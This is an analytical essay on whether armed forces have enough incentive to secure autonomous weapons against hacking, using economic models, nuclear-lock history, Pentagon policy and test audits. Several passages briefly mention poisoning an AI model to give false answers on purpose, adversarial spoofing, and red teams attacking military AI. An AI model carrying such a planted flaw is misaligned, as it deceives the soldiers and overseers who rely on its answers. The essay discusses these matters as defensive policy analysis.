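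In *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, the law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016) favours an existing military procedure, legal weapons review, over a new treaty. In these reviews, a state examines a new weapon to decide whether, where and how its forces may lawfully use it. The reviews cover design, performance and reliability engineering. Anderson thinks they can adapt to complex software, for example by adopting engineers' measures of error and by starting while the weapon is still being designed. States could then develop common standards from experience, beginning with friends and allies. A treaty written before the weapons existed could contain only abstract principles, and Anderson feared that it might permanently prevent states from finding stable rules.

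Anderson is not writing about hacked weapons, and a legal review of a weapon need not include an attempt to hack it. The review is also a legal duty for states that have joined Additional Protocol I, so it is not purely voluntary. The point about timing has also weakened since 2016. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that can finish an attack by themselves when jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Anderson also says that common standards require states to share information, and armies are probably especially reluctant to reveal flaws in their own weapons.

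One of Anderson's arguments weakens Bogosian's hope that the threat of punishment will make people careful. Anderson thinks autonomous weapons add nothing new by dividing responsibility, because every military already divides its work among specialists who depend on people they have never met. That may be right, but someone who expects to take only part of the blame has less reason to be careful than someone who expects to take all of it.

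### How much security would a rational owner buy?

A standard economic model of the incentive to invest in security comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which considers a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting its information. If the firm spends z, the chance of a compromise is p(z), and the firm loses L if one occurs. It chooses z to minimize its expected total cost, z + p(z)L. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending always reduces the risk, that each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before, and that no finite amount eliminates it.

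Take a fleet of drones whose compromise would cost an army $500 million. Without extra security the chance of compromise is 20 percent, so the expected loss is $100 million. Measure z in millions of dollars, and let p(z) = 0.2/(1 + z). *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, uses the same formula for some of the databases of an imaginary manufacturer of household appliances. The army's total cost is z + 100/(1 + z), which gives these results:

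| Spending on security ($ million) | Chance of compromise | Expected loss ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 4% | 20 | 24 |
| 9 | 2% | 10 | 19 |
| 19 | 1% | 5 | 24 |
| 99 | 0.2% | 1 | 100 |

The army should keep spending as long as an extra dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. When it has spent $z million, an extra dollar saves 100/(1 + z)² dollars. This equals one dollar when 1 + z = 10, so the best amount to spend is $9 million.

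This result supports Bogosian's side, because the army removes nine-tenths of the risk without being ordered to. But it deliberately leaves a 2 percent risk, because halving that would cost another $10 million and save only $5 million. So even if an enemy takes over its drones, the army may have made no mistake by its own standards.

The figures depend heavily on the formula. Gordon and Loeb also study a family of formulas in which each million spent cuts the risk by the same proportion. If each million cut the drones' risk to a fifth of what it was, the army would spend only about $3.2 million and end up with a risk of about 0.12 percent. With these formulas, an owner may also rationally spend nothing on a very exposed system, because protecting it would cost too much. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra security is worth buying only if the initial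 chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. They prove that for both types of formula, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss.

The model assumes that the army already has the drones, but it can easily include Bogosian's point about adoption. The army should field the drones only if they are worth more to it than $19 million, the combined cost of the security and the remaining risk. If securing them reasonably well is very expensive, that figure rises and the army may buy something else. If the drones are valuable enough, the army will field them even if the risk is large.

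Gordon and Loeb also treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but a real enemy chooses what to attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the original model's spending levels are generally too low. The best level may even equal the full amount the defender stands to lose. The extra spending is still in the owner's interest, so this finding is consistent with the incentive argument, but an army that ignores how the enemy will respond will probably spend too little on security.

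Gordon and Loeb say that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes an owner who cares only about the average outcome, but an army that could lose its whole fleet at once probably cares about the worst outcome too. A more cautious army would spend more than $9 million. The model also leaves out cases where one investment protects several systems with related weaknesses. The drones are such a case, and the example fits the model only because it treats the fleet as a single system.

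### What the conclusion depends on

For an owner's self-interest to produce enough security for everyone, four conditions have to hold:

- The owner bears the whole loss.
- The owner knows the risk.
- The owner can judge the supplier's work.
- The owner has time to fix what it finds.

The model helps show why each of these conditions matters, but whether real armies meet them has to be judged from their record. The loss L includes only what the owner loses, so an army that also counted harm to outsiders would spend more.

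An army that underestimates the risk can spend too little on security while believing it has spent enough. If it thinks the initial risk is 2 percent when it is actually 20 percent, it will spend about $2.2 million. The true remaining risk will be about 6.3 percent, more than three times what a well-informed army would accept. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that no simple procedure exists for estimating these probabilities. Armies also have few known cases of hacked autonomous weapons to learn from.

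An army often buys security as part of the weapon, so it needs to know whether it paid for real protection or only for a supplier's assurances. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, raised a related worry in March 2026. He feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to give false answers on purpose, and he wanted several AI suppliers so that the military would not depend on one.

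This is some evidence for the incentive argument, because an owner was thinking about compromise without a treaty requiring it to. But Michael was speaking during a bitter dispute with one supplier, Anthropic, over limits on military use of its AI. He said the Pentagon's leaders had realised only that year how much they depended on the company. Having several suppliers would also only help an army replace a poisoned model, not detect it.

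In Gordon and Loeb's model, the owner's decision and its results all happen at once. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds time to the model. Attacks come in bursts, as they do when hackers learn of a new weakness, and security loses value as technology ages. An owner who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one who follows a fixed plan. An army can't easily adjust this way when its drones are already in flight, or in a war that uses up every drone as soon as it arrives.

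A disabled weapon fits the four conditions best. The army bears most of the loss and usually notices it, and it can prepare by jamming its own drones in exercises, which also tests whether they perform as the supplier promised. A weapon turned on the army's own troops fits fairly well too, although the army may not discover the weakness in time. Stolen software fits less well, because an army that never learns of the theft won't know there is anything to fix.

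The model fits worst when an intruder turns a weapon on third parties. L, the army's own loss, leaves out most of the harm, and the army may learn of the attack late, or from an enemy it doesn't believe. Self-interest still gives outsiders some protection, because a check that stops an intruder from turning the drones on the army's own soldiers can also protect truck drivers. But in the model, the army considers only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on that check.

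## Where do a military's own interests fall short?

Harm to outsiders is the most obvious weakness in the incentive argument, but an army can also neglect security because a rival is rushing to deploy weapons, because security measures get in its own soldiers' way, or because it can't tell secure software from insecure software.

### Harm to others

Suppose a compromise would cost the army $500 million, as before, and cost other people a further $1,500 million. Spending z million dollars on security still reduces the chance of a compromise to 0.2/(1 + z). The expected cost to everyone, including the army, is z + 400/(1 + z) million dollars, which is lowest when the army spends $19 million. But the army still spends only $9 million, because its own losses haven't changed.

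| Spending on security ($ million) | Chance of compromise | Army's expected loss ($ million) | Others' expected loss ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2% | 10 | 30 | 49 |
| 19 | 1% | 5 | 15 | 39 |

The army has no reason of its own to spend the extra $10 million, even though it would save outsiders $15 million. The shortfall grows with the harm to outsiders. If they stood to lose $49.5 billion, perhaps because hijacked drones might start a war, the best amount to spend would be $99 million, but the army would still spend $9 million.

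A defender of the incentive argument can answer that much of this harm comes back to the owner as blame, demands for compensation or retaliation. If the army expected to compensate outsiders for half of their losses, it would spend about $14.8 million, and the total cost would be about $40 million, only slightly above the minimum of $39 million. Even partial accountability therefore closes most of the gap in this model.

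Probably less than half would come back in practice. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Nobody disputed who had fired the missile. After a hack, the owner can blame an intruder, and an owner that ordered the attack itself can falsely do the same. Truck drivers whose government is weak, or is at war with the owner, may get nothing.

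Retaliation is also a worse remedy than compensation, because it adds new harm. If a third country took over one of the army's drones and attacked a neighbour's border post with it, the neighbour would identify the drone from its wreckage and prepare to retaliate against the army. The army would truthfully deny ordering the attack, but the neighbour could not rely on that denial, because the army would probably say the same if it had given the order.

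Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, give two reasons to worry about this sort of incident. Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will find it easier to start small conflicts, which can grow when the two sides are evenly matched. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about what a weapon's targeting software can do and whether anyone has used it without human oversight. A neighbour that doesn't know how autonomous the drone was will struggle to judge whether an officer, a bug or a hacker made it target the border post.

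The neighbour may also have little time to decide. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the danger of a "flash war". The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before people can intervene. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but armies have no equivalent. Scharre also says that soldiers will more or less understand an order to defend themselves but not start a war, and he is not confident that an AI system would.

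Scharre's example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew that the system was new, thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and learned that ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A hijacked drone would be a harder case because the border post would really have been destroyed, and the neighbour would have to work out who had given the order.

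### Allies on the same network

Outsiders can include an army's own allies. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, ask whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk depends on what others do. In their first example, an airline that checks its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

Two allied armies that share target data or software updates are in a similar position. Suppose that each has a 20 percent chance of a direct break-in, that protection costs $90 million and stops such break-ins completely, and that an intruder who compromises one army always reaches the other. Each would lose $500 million. One army's expected cost, including what it spends on protection, is then:

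| | Ally is protected | Ally is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Army buys protection | $90 million | $190 million |
| Army does not | $100 million | $180 million |

If the ally is protected, the army saves $10 million by protecting itself too. If the ally is unprotected, the army is better off not buying protection, because the intruder may get in through the ally anyway. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both armies buy protection or that neither does, and each pays twice as much if neither does. Kunreuther and Heal find that the same two outcomes hold for a wide range of costs and risks when the parties are alike.

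They also find that the incentive to invest falls towards zero in some situations as the number of unprotected parties grows. In the example, protection is worth $100 million to an army whose allies are all secure, but only about $11 million to an army with ten unprotected allies.

This is probably the easiest of these problems for armed forces to solve by themselves. Allies already negotiate technical standards, and a strong ally can pay for a weaker one's security or refuse to connect to its network. Neither option helps much against an enemy, which doesn't want to cooperate.

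### Racing a rival

Two rival armies are about to introduce similar drones. Each can test fully, which takes another year, or field fast. Give each army a score that reflects both its military position and the damage it expects from hacks. In each cell below, army A's score comes first. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B tests fully | B fields fast |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
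| A fields fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each army scores one point more by fielding fast, whatever the other does. So both field fast and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had tested. Neither army is being careless or stupid, because either would score lower if it alone switched to testing.

The second table is an assurance game. The only change is that an army that rushes while its rival tests now scores 2 instead of 4:

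| | B tests fully | B fields fast |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fields fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each army wants to test if the other does, and rushes only because it fears the other will rush. With these scores, an army should test if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test.

A weapon that an army rushes into service and then loses to hackers confers no advantage, as supporters of the incentive argument can point out, but the army has to decide before it knows whether hackers will succeed. Suppose that rushing ahead of a rival that tests is worth 5 if nobody hacks the drones in time and 0 if somebody does. If the chance of a hack is 20 percent, rushing is worth 4 on average, and the armies are in the prisoner's dilemma. At 60 percent it is worth 2, and they are in the assurance game. The change from one game to the other comes at 40 percent. A higher risk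 would also help an army that had tested while its rival rushed, so if the risk is high enough, testing is best whatever the rival does. The supporters' point therefore holds for weapons that enemies can hack easily, but not for weapons with a moderate risk, which an army might reasonably gamble on.

#### A model of the race

In these tables, an army either tests fully or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let safety vary by degree. They designed the model for a race to build the first powerful AI, but say it can apply to other technological races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

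In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

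Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk rises to 80 percent. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, the risk disappears. It also disappears if μ doubles, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

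In the model, risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two bitter enemies and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if both know both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take chances. This result applies only to openness about how strong the teams are. The model does not consider what would happen if teams could see how carefully their rivals were testing.

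In this model, the winner gains nothing from a disaster, yet the teams still cut corners. This suggests that the worthlessness of a hacked weapon is not enough to prevent a rush. However, a disaster in the model is equally bad for the loser, while a real army whose drones fail gives its enemy an opening. If the loser instead gets the full value of success whenever the winner's project fails, the same method gives a disaster risk of 25 percent, rather than 50 percent, for the two bitter enemies with μ = 1. The incentive to avoid being hacked therefore lowers the risk but leaves it very high.

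A real arms competition also has no fixed end, and a second-best drone is still useful. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, examines how the danger of a race between states varies with their positions and with how much performance they must give up for safety. In its account, competition and externalities, meaning harm to outsiders, can each make states take more risks, and together they can start a race to the bottom.

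#### Which game are armies playing?

Scharre sees strong competitive pressure to take people out of decisions, at least in some kinds of combat. He quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad but faster decisions. An army might then feel forced to speed up. But Scharre also describes armed forces as conservative about new ways of fighting. He thinks working out how to use a technology usually matters more than having it first, which would make the assurance game more likely.

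Officials' statements don't settle whether militaries face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Lawfare reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. He was not talking specifically about hacking. His remark seems to fit a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits an assurance game in which he expected China to rush.

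An army's response to learning that its rival has slowed down would be more informative. In an assurance game it would use the time to test, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would press its advantage. It would also help to know how often enemies hack hurriedly fielded weapons before those weapons have done their job, and how long a head start lasts. In Ukraine, each side has often adapted to the other's drones within months or even weeks. At that pace, a year of testing could take up a drone's whole useful life, so a prisoner's dilemma seems more likely in the middle of a war than in peacetime.

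Beliefs play a different role in each game. Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there is no AI arms race, but that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. In an assurance game, such a false belief is enough to make both sides rush. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would rush even if each knew the other was testing, so reassurance alone would not help.

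### Locks on nuclear weapons

Even a military with no rival may resist security measures that make its weapons harder to use. The best-documented example involves the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code.

Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on its NATO allies' aircraft. Inspectors from Washington found a fully armed plane on a runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only guard was an 18-year-old American with a carbine. The inspectors asked him what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

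President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive. American officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon and about a "psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy also wondered whether the existing arrangements were legal.

Kennedy's order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Attached was a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible purposes for the locks, from the technically easiest to the hardest:

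- stopping a single psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop an individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use. It could not fully deter them unless the weapons destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

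The armed forces worried mainly that weapons would fail when needed. Scharre calls the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". A nuclear weapon must always work after a proper order and never without one, but a safeguard against unauthorised use can also block an authorised launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The engineers first called the locks "prescribed" action links, then changed the word to "permissive", partly to make them more acceptable to the military.

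Wiesner replied that the locks were simple and would not make the weapons less reliable, although a weapon would be useless if its code never arrived. As a fallback, headquarters could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the existing level of readiness but give up the security the lock had added.

#### The dispute over the zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on those missiles until a feasibility study was complete, and what happened after that is disputed.

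Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that the Minuteman missiles did get locks, but that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled them, set every code to eight zeros. As part of the launch checklist, crews had to make sure nobody had dialled in anything else. In Blair's account, SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock getting in the way of a wartime order. Robert McNamara, who had been defense secretary when the missiles entered service, believed he had personally seen to the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

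Congress later asked whether this was true. The military replied that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A manual in force in 1973 stated that the eight code switches would normally be at zero, and its launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The 1978 version included such a step. Between the two versions, SAC had replaced the panels with ones that needed a code from higher authority. Blair also quoted SAC's declassified history of 1977, which said the change required "removing the launch enable code" from the launch control centres.

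The two sides may partly disagree about whether a row of zeros that everyone knows counts as a code. On the more important question of whether crews needed a code from outside to launch, Blair has the better evidence, since SAC could hardly have removed a code from the control centres unless the crews already had it. Before 1977 they did not need one, although the missiles had some protection because two officers still had to turn keys.

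Blair's two accounts suggest different reasons for the change. In the 2004 column, he described pressing the Air Force and Congress about terrorists seizing a launch centre, then noted that SAC activated the locks in 1977. The 2015 paper says that SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crew members, who would be on duty more often and need to sleep during their shifts. A real code would make it safe for one officer to sleep. If that explanation is right, SAC did without the lock when its only benefit was security and accepted it when it also saved staff.

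This history partly supports the incentive argument. People also die when a weapon fails in battle, so the generals' worry about readiness was legitimate. They eventually accepted locks in Europe, partly because they could spread out locked weapons in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without losing control of them. The locks also required no treaty, because civilians in the same government ordered them. But in 1981, nearly twenty years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks instead of electronic ones. And if Blair is right, the defense secretary did not know how little his own order had achieved.

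Autonomous drones involve the same conflict on a smaller scale. An army could require two officers with separate keys to approve every target list, which would make it much harder for one person to add a civilian truck. But if a unit comes under attack when one of those officers is dead or asleep, it won't be able to launch its drones. Soldiers who foresee this will be tempted to share their keys, and headquarters may never find out.

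#### Sharing the locks

A government sometimes wants its rivals' weapons to be secure too, since an unauthorised launch could hit its own cities. American officials reportedly offered information about locks to the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but the Soviets weren't interested. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a *New York Times* report that the United States also helped France and Russia with sensitive aspects of nuclear security.

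The same report describes why Washington did not share its locks with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Many government experts wanted to share them because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most exposed to terrorists. Others believed that sharing would break the law or teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, a worry that had also kept the Clinton administration from sharing the locks with China. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could turn off their warheads.

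### Software that buyers cannot judge

Every weapons buyer faces the problem behind Pakistan's suspicion, because test flights don't reveal a backdoor or a careless mistake in the software.

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of used cars, that good products can be driven out of a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose that secure drone software is worth $20 million to an army and costs $16 million to write, while insecure software is worth $8 million and costs $5 million. Half the suppliers offer each kind, and all say theirs is secure. An army that can't tell the difference will pay at most the average value, $14 million. At that price, the honest suppliers lose money and leave. The army is left with insecure software, although it would have paid more than $16 million for software it knew was secure.

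Procurement officers may have further reasons not to look closely. Suppose a fleet has a 20 percent chance of being compromised, spread evenly over ten years of service. An officer who moves on after the first two years will be in the post for only about 4 percentage points of that risk. But everyone will notice if the drones arrive six months late, and superiors may count the delay against the officer at the next promotion. Bogosian hopes that armies will punish buyers who failed to check, which is reasonable in principle, but a buyer may have retired by the time anyone discovers the flaw.

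Armed forces have advantages over someone buying a used car. They can demand to see the source code, hire a red team, write penalties into the contract and stop buying from a supplier that misled them. A large army that buys from the same few companies for decades can also learn a lot about which ones do good work. These remedies help, but a red team that finds no flaws may have missed some.

Smaller buyers are worse off. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it. A country that orders forty from abroad probably can't afford a first-rate red team, and its order is too small to persuade the manufacturer to share the source code. The manufacturer's government may also object to sharing it, since anyone who can inspect the code for flaws can also learn how to exploit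 them.

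## What do armed forces do to secure their weapons, and how well has it worked?

Large armed forces have more options than countries that buy small numbers of drones from abroad. They can write security rules for their suppliers, pay people to try to hack their weapons, and commission software that is very hard to break into. Most of what outsiders know about how well this works comes from the United States, where Congress requires reports on weapons tests and has its own auditors.

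### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version dealt with outsiders who take control of a weapon. The 2023 version refers more broadly to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which would include someone who adds a truck to a target list without accessing the drone itself.

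Designers must include cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. If the weapon uses AI, it must also withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must repeatedly attack the weapon's computers and networks, and check that it works against an enemy who adapts. After the weapon enters service, its owner must keep watching for changes in the software or the battlefield that require more tests.

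The directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, cyberattacks, decoys and "infiltration into the industrial supply chain". It aims to reduce unintended engagements, meaning attacks on anyone or anything that the commanders did not mean to target. If a hacked drone killed a truck driver, the Pentagon's rules would count that as a failure, even if the driver was a foreigner whose death did the army little harm. On paper, this brings what the army counts as a failure closer to the harm that other people suffer.

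The goal is only to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the Pentagon decides what is acceptable, so the gap remains. The rational owner in Gordon and Loeb's model similarly decides how much risk to accept.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They must first confirm that the design includes protection against hacking and tampering, and later that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions. Some weapons, such as guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, skip this review but must still meet the rules on design and testing.

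In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The security rules still apply, but the waiver removes the step where senior officials check compliance. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision made the review clearer without adding major new limits. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time.

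### Attacking your own weapons

The developer of a weapon tests whether the weapon meets its specifications. Operational testers then give it to ordinary soldiers, in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange, and see whether the unit can do its job. American testers usually examine cybersecurity in two steps. First they look for weaknesses with the developer's help, for example by scanning the software. Later a red team plays the enemy and attacks while the soldiers carry out a mission. The testers record whether the red team got in, whether the soldiers noticed, and whether the soldiers could still finish the mission.

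The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, oversees much of this work. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes red teams that stay inside military networks for long periods, as a foreign intelligence service would, instead of attacking only during an exercise. On nine missions, testers tried to enter military buildings in person. At several sites, they found weaknesses that would let an intruder who got inside attack the computers.

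Red teams have less freedom than a real enemy. Commanders were wary of simulated attacks that might spoil the rest of an exercise, so they generally allowed only controlled, low-impact ones.

Red teams also know much more about breaking into networks than about attacking AI. Scanning a drone's software for bugs won't show whether a painted pattern can fool the drone. In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team for attacking AI. The team is meant to combine physical tricks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare, and to test them in exercises against autonomous vehicles and drones that the military expects to field within a few years.

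DOT&E was still developing its methods too. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it held three working groups on how to assess systems that use AI. The military is therefore fielding autonomous weapons while still learning how to test them for one of their most distinctive weaknesses.

### Building weapons that are harder to misuse

Testing can reveal flaws in a program but can't show that none remain. Mathematical verification can rule out whole classes of flaw. Engineers write a precise description of what a program may do, then prove that the code never departs from it, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

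DARPA tried this on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One of the aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers rebuilt part of its software around seL4, a verified program of about 10,000 lines that divides a computer into compartments and controls what passes between them. An intruder who takes over the camera software should then be unable to reach the software that flies the helicopter.

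In 2015 a red team started with access to one compartment and failed to break out in six weeks, according to Kevin Hartnett's *Quanta* article *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a February 2017 flight in Arizona in which a helicopter flew itself around some hills, with a safety pilot on board who never touched the controls. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the central mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not make the flight unsafe.

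This is probably the best public evidence that an army can make an aircraft very hard to hijack. But the proof covers only the verified code and assumes that the hardware works as described. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and an F-35 fighter runs more than eight million lines of code. AI that writes proofs should make verification less work.

HACMS protected the helicopter's flight controls, but an autonomous weapon also has to choose what to attack. Making proofs easier to produce won't help with target recognition, because nobody can write a precise description of what a tank looks like to a camera. An engineer can prove that the recognition model can't access the flight controls, but not that it will never mistake a bus for a tank.

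Signed updates are a more ordinary protection, and armies can strengthen them. A weapon can keep a counter that stops an attacker from reinstalling an old, properly signed version with a known flaw. If the weapon requires signatures from two separate offices, a thief with one stolen key can't install an update. Neither step helps if someone altered the file before it was signed, as may have happened with the truck.

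Updates also create a conflict within the American rules. Directive 3000.09 requires that owners be able to reprogram their weapons quickly to correct bad behaviour, but it also requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work. A dangerous flaw may therefore stay unfixed until the tests are finished.

Fail-safe design limits the damage from hacks that succeed. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request input from an operator. Suppose each of the army's two hundred drones carries a small separate computer that stores only the boundary of the search area and a time limit, and disarms the warhead outside them. Somebody who has added trucks to the target list can still kill drivers inside the boundary, but can't send the drones to attack a city 50 kilometres away. The separate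 computer needs its own reliable way to determine its position, or a false navigation signal will fool it too.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. If drones abort whenever they lose a signal, the enemy can defeat them with a jammer. A gun that shuts down when it detects tampering may leave a ship's crew defenceless against a missile. Soldiers who keep losing drones because of safety limits will want looser limits. American generals had a similar concern about nuclear weapons, fearing that locks would stop them from working in a war.

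### Can an army trust its suppliers?

Private companies build most of these protections, and they tend to build what the contract requires. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined five weapons programmes. Three of their contracts included no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them.

The US Army plans to inspect more of what it buys. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army will use AI to examine suppliers' code in an isolated environment before the software joins its network. The main aim is to bring in new software faster. Faster reviews could improve security if the old ones were so slow that units looked for ways around them, but the emphasis on speed also creates pressure to approve code quickly.

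Inspecting code is less useful for an AI model, because an inspector can't tell from the model's numerical weights how it will behave, and the next update may change them all. Whoever trains the model has great power over it. That power became a legal question in 2026, in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

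On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

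The majority's point makes technical sense, since anyone who can change a model can change what it recognises as a target. But every company that supplies and updates a model can do this, including any that replaces Anthropic. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by keeping its own copies of models, running them on computers that the supplier can't reach, and testing each update before installing it. The case is also poor evidence of how carefully the Pentagon handles this risk in general, because it arose from a dispute over who decides what the military may do with AI.

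### What the tests have found

The best-known findings come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. It found that nearly every weapon tested while under development had vulnerabilities that could stop it from doing its mission. In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

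The soldiers often didn't notice the attacks. One team kept crashing a system, but its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. In another test, the intrusion detection software detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so nobody paid attention to it.

Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had access or information that an enemy would lack. This objection is sometimes fair, but the testers also had only days or weeks and often stopped once they had proved their point, while an enemy can spend years on the same weapon. The failure to fix known vulnerabilities is harder to excuse. In one programme, testers found that the developers had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment.

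DOT&E's latest figures look better at first. The office rates whether systems can do their mission (effectiveness), are reliable and usable enough for soldiers to operate (suitability), and can withstand attack (survivability).

| Systems rated fully | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
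| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |

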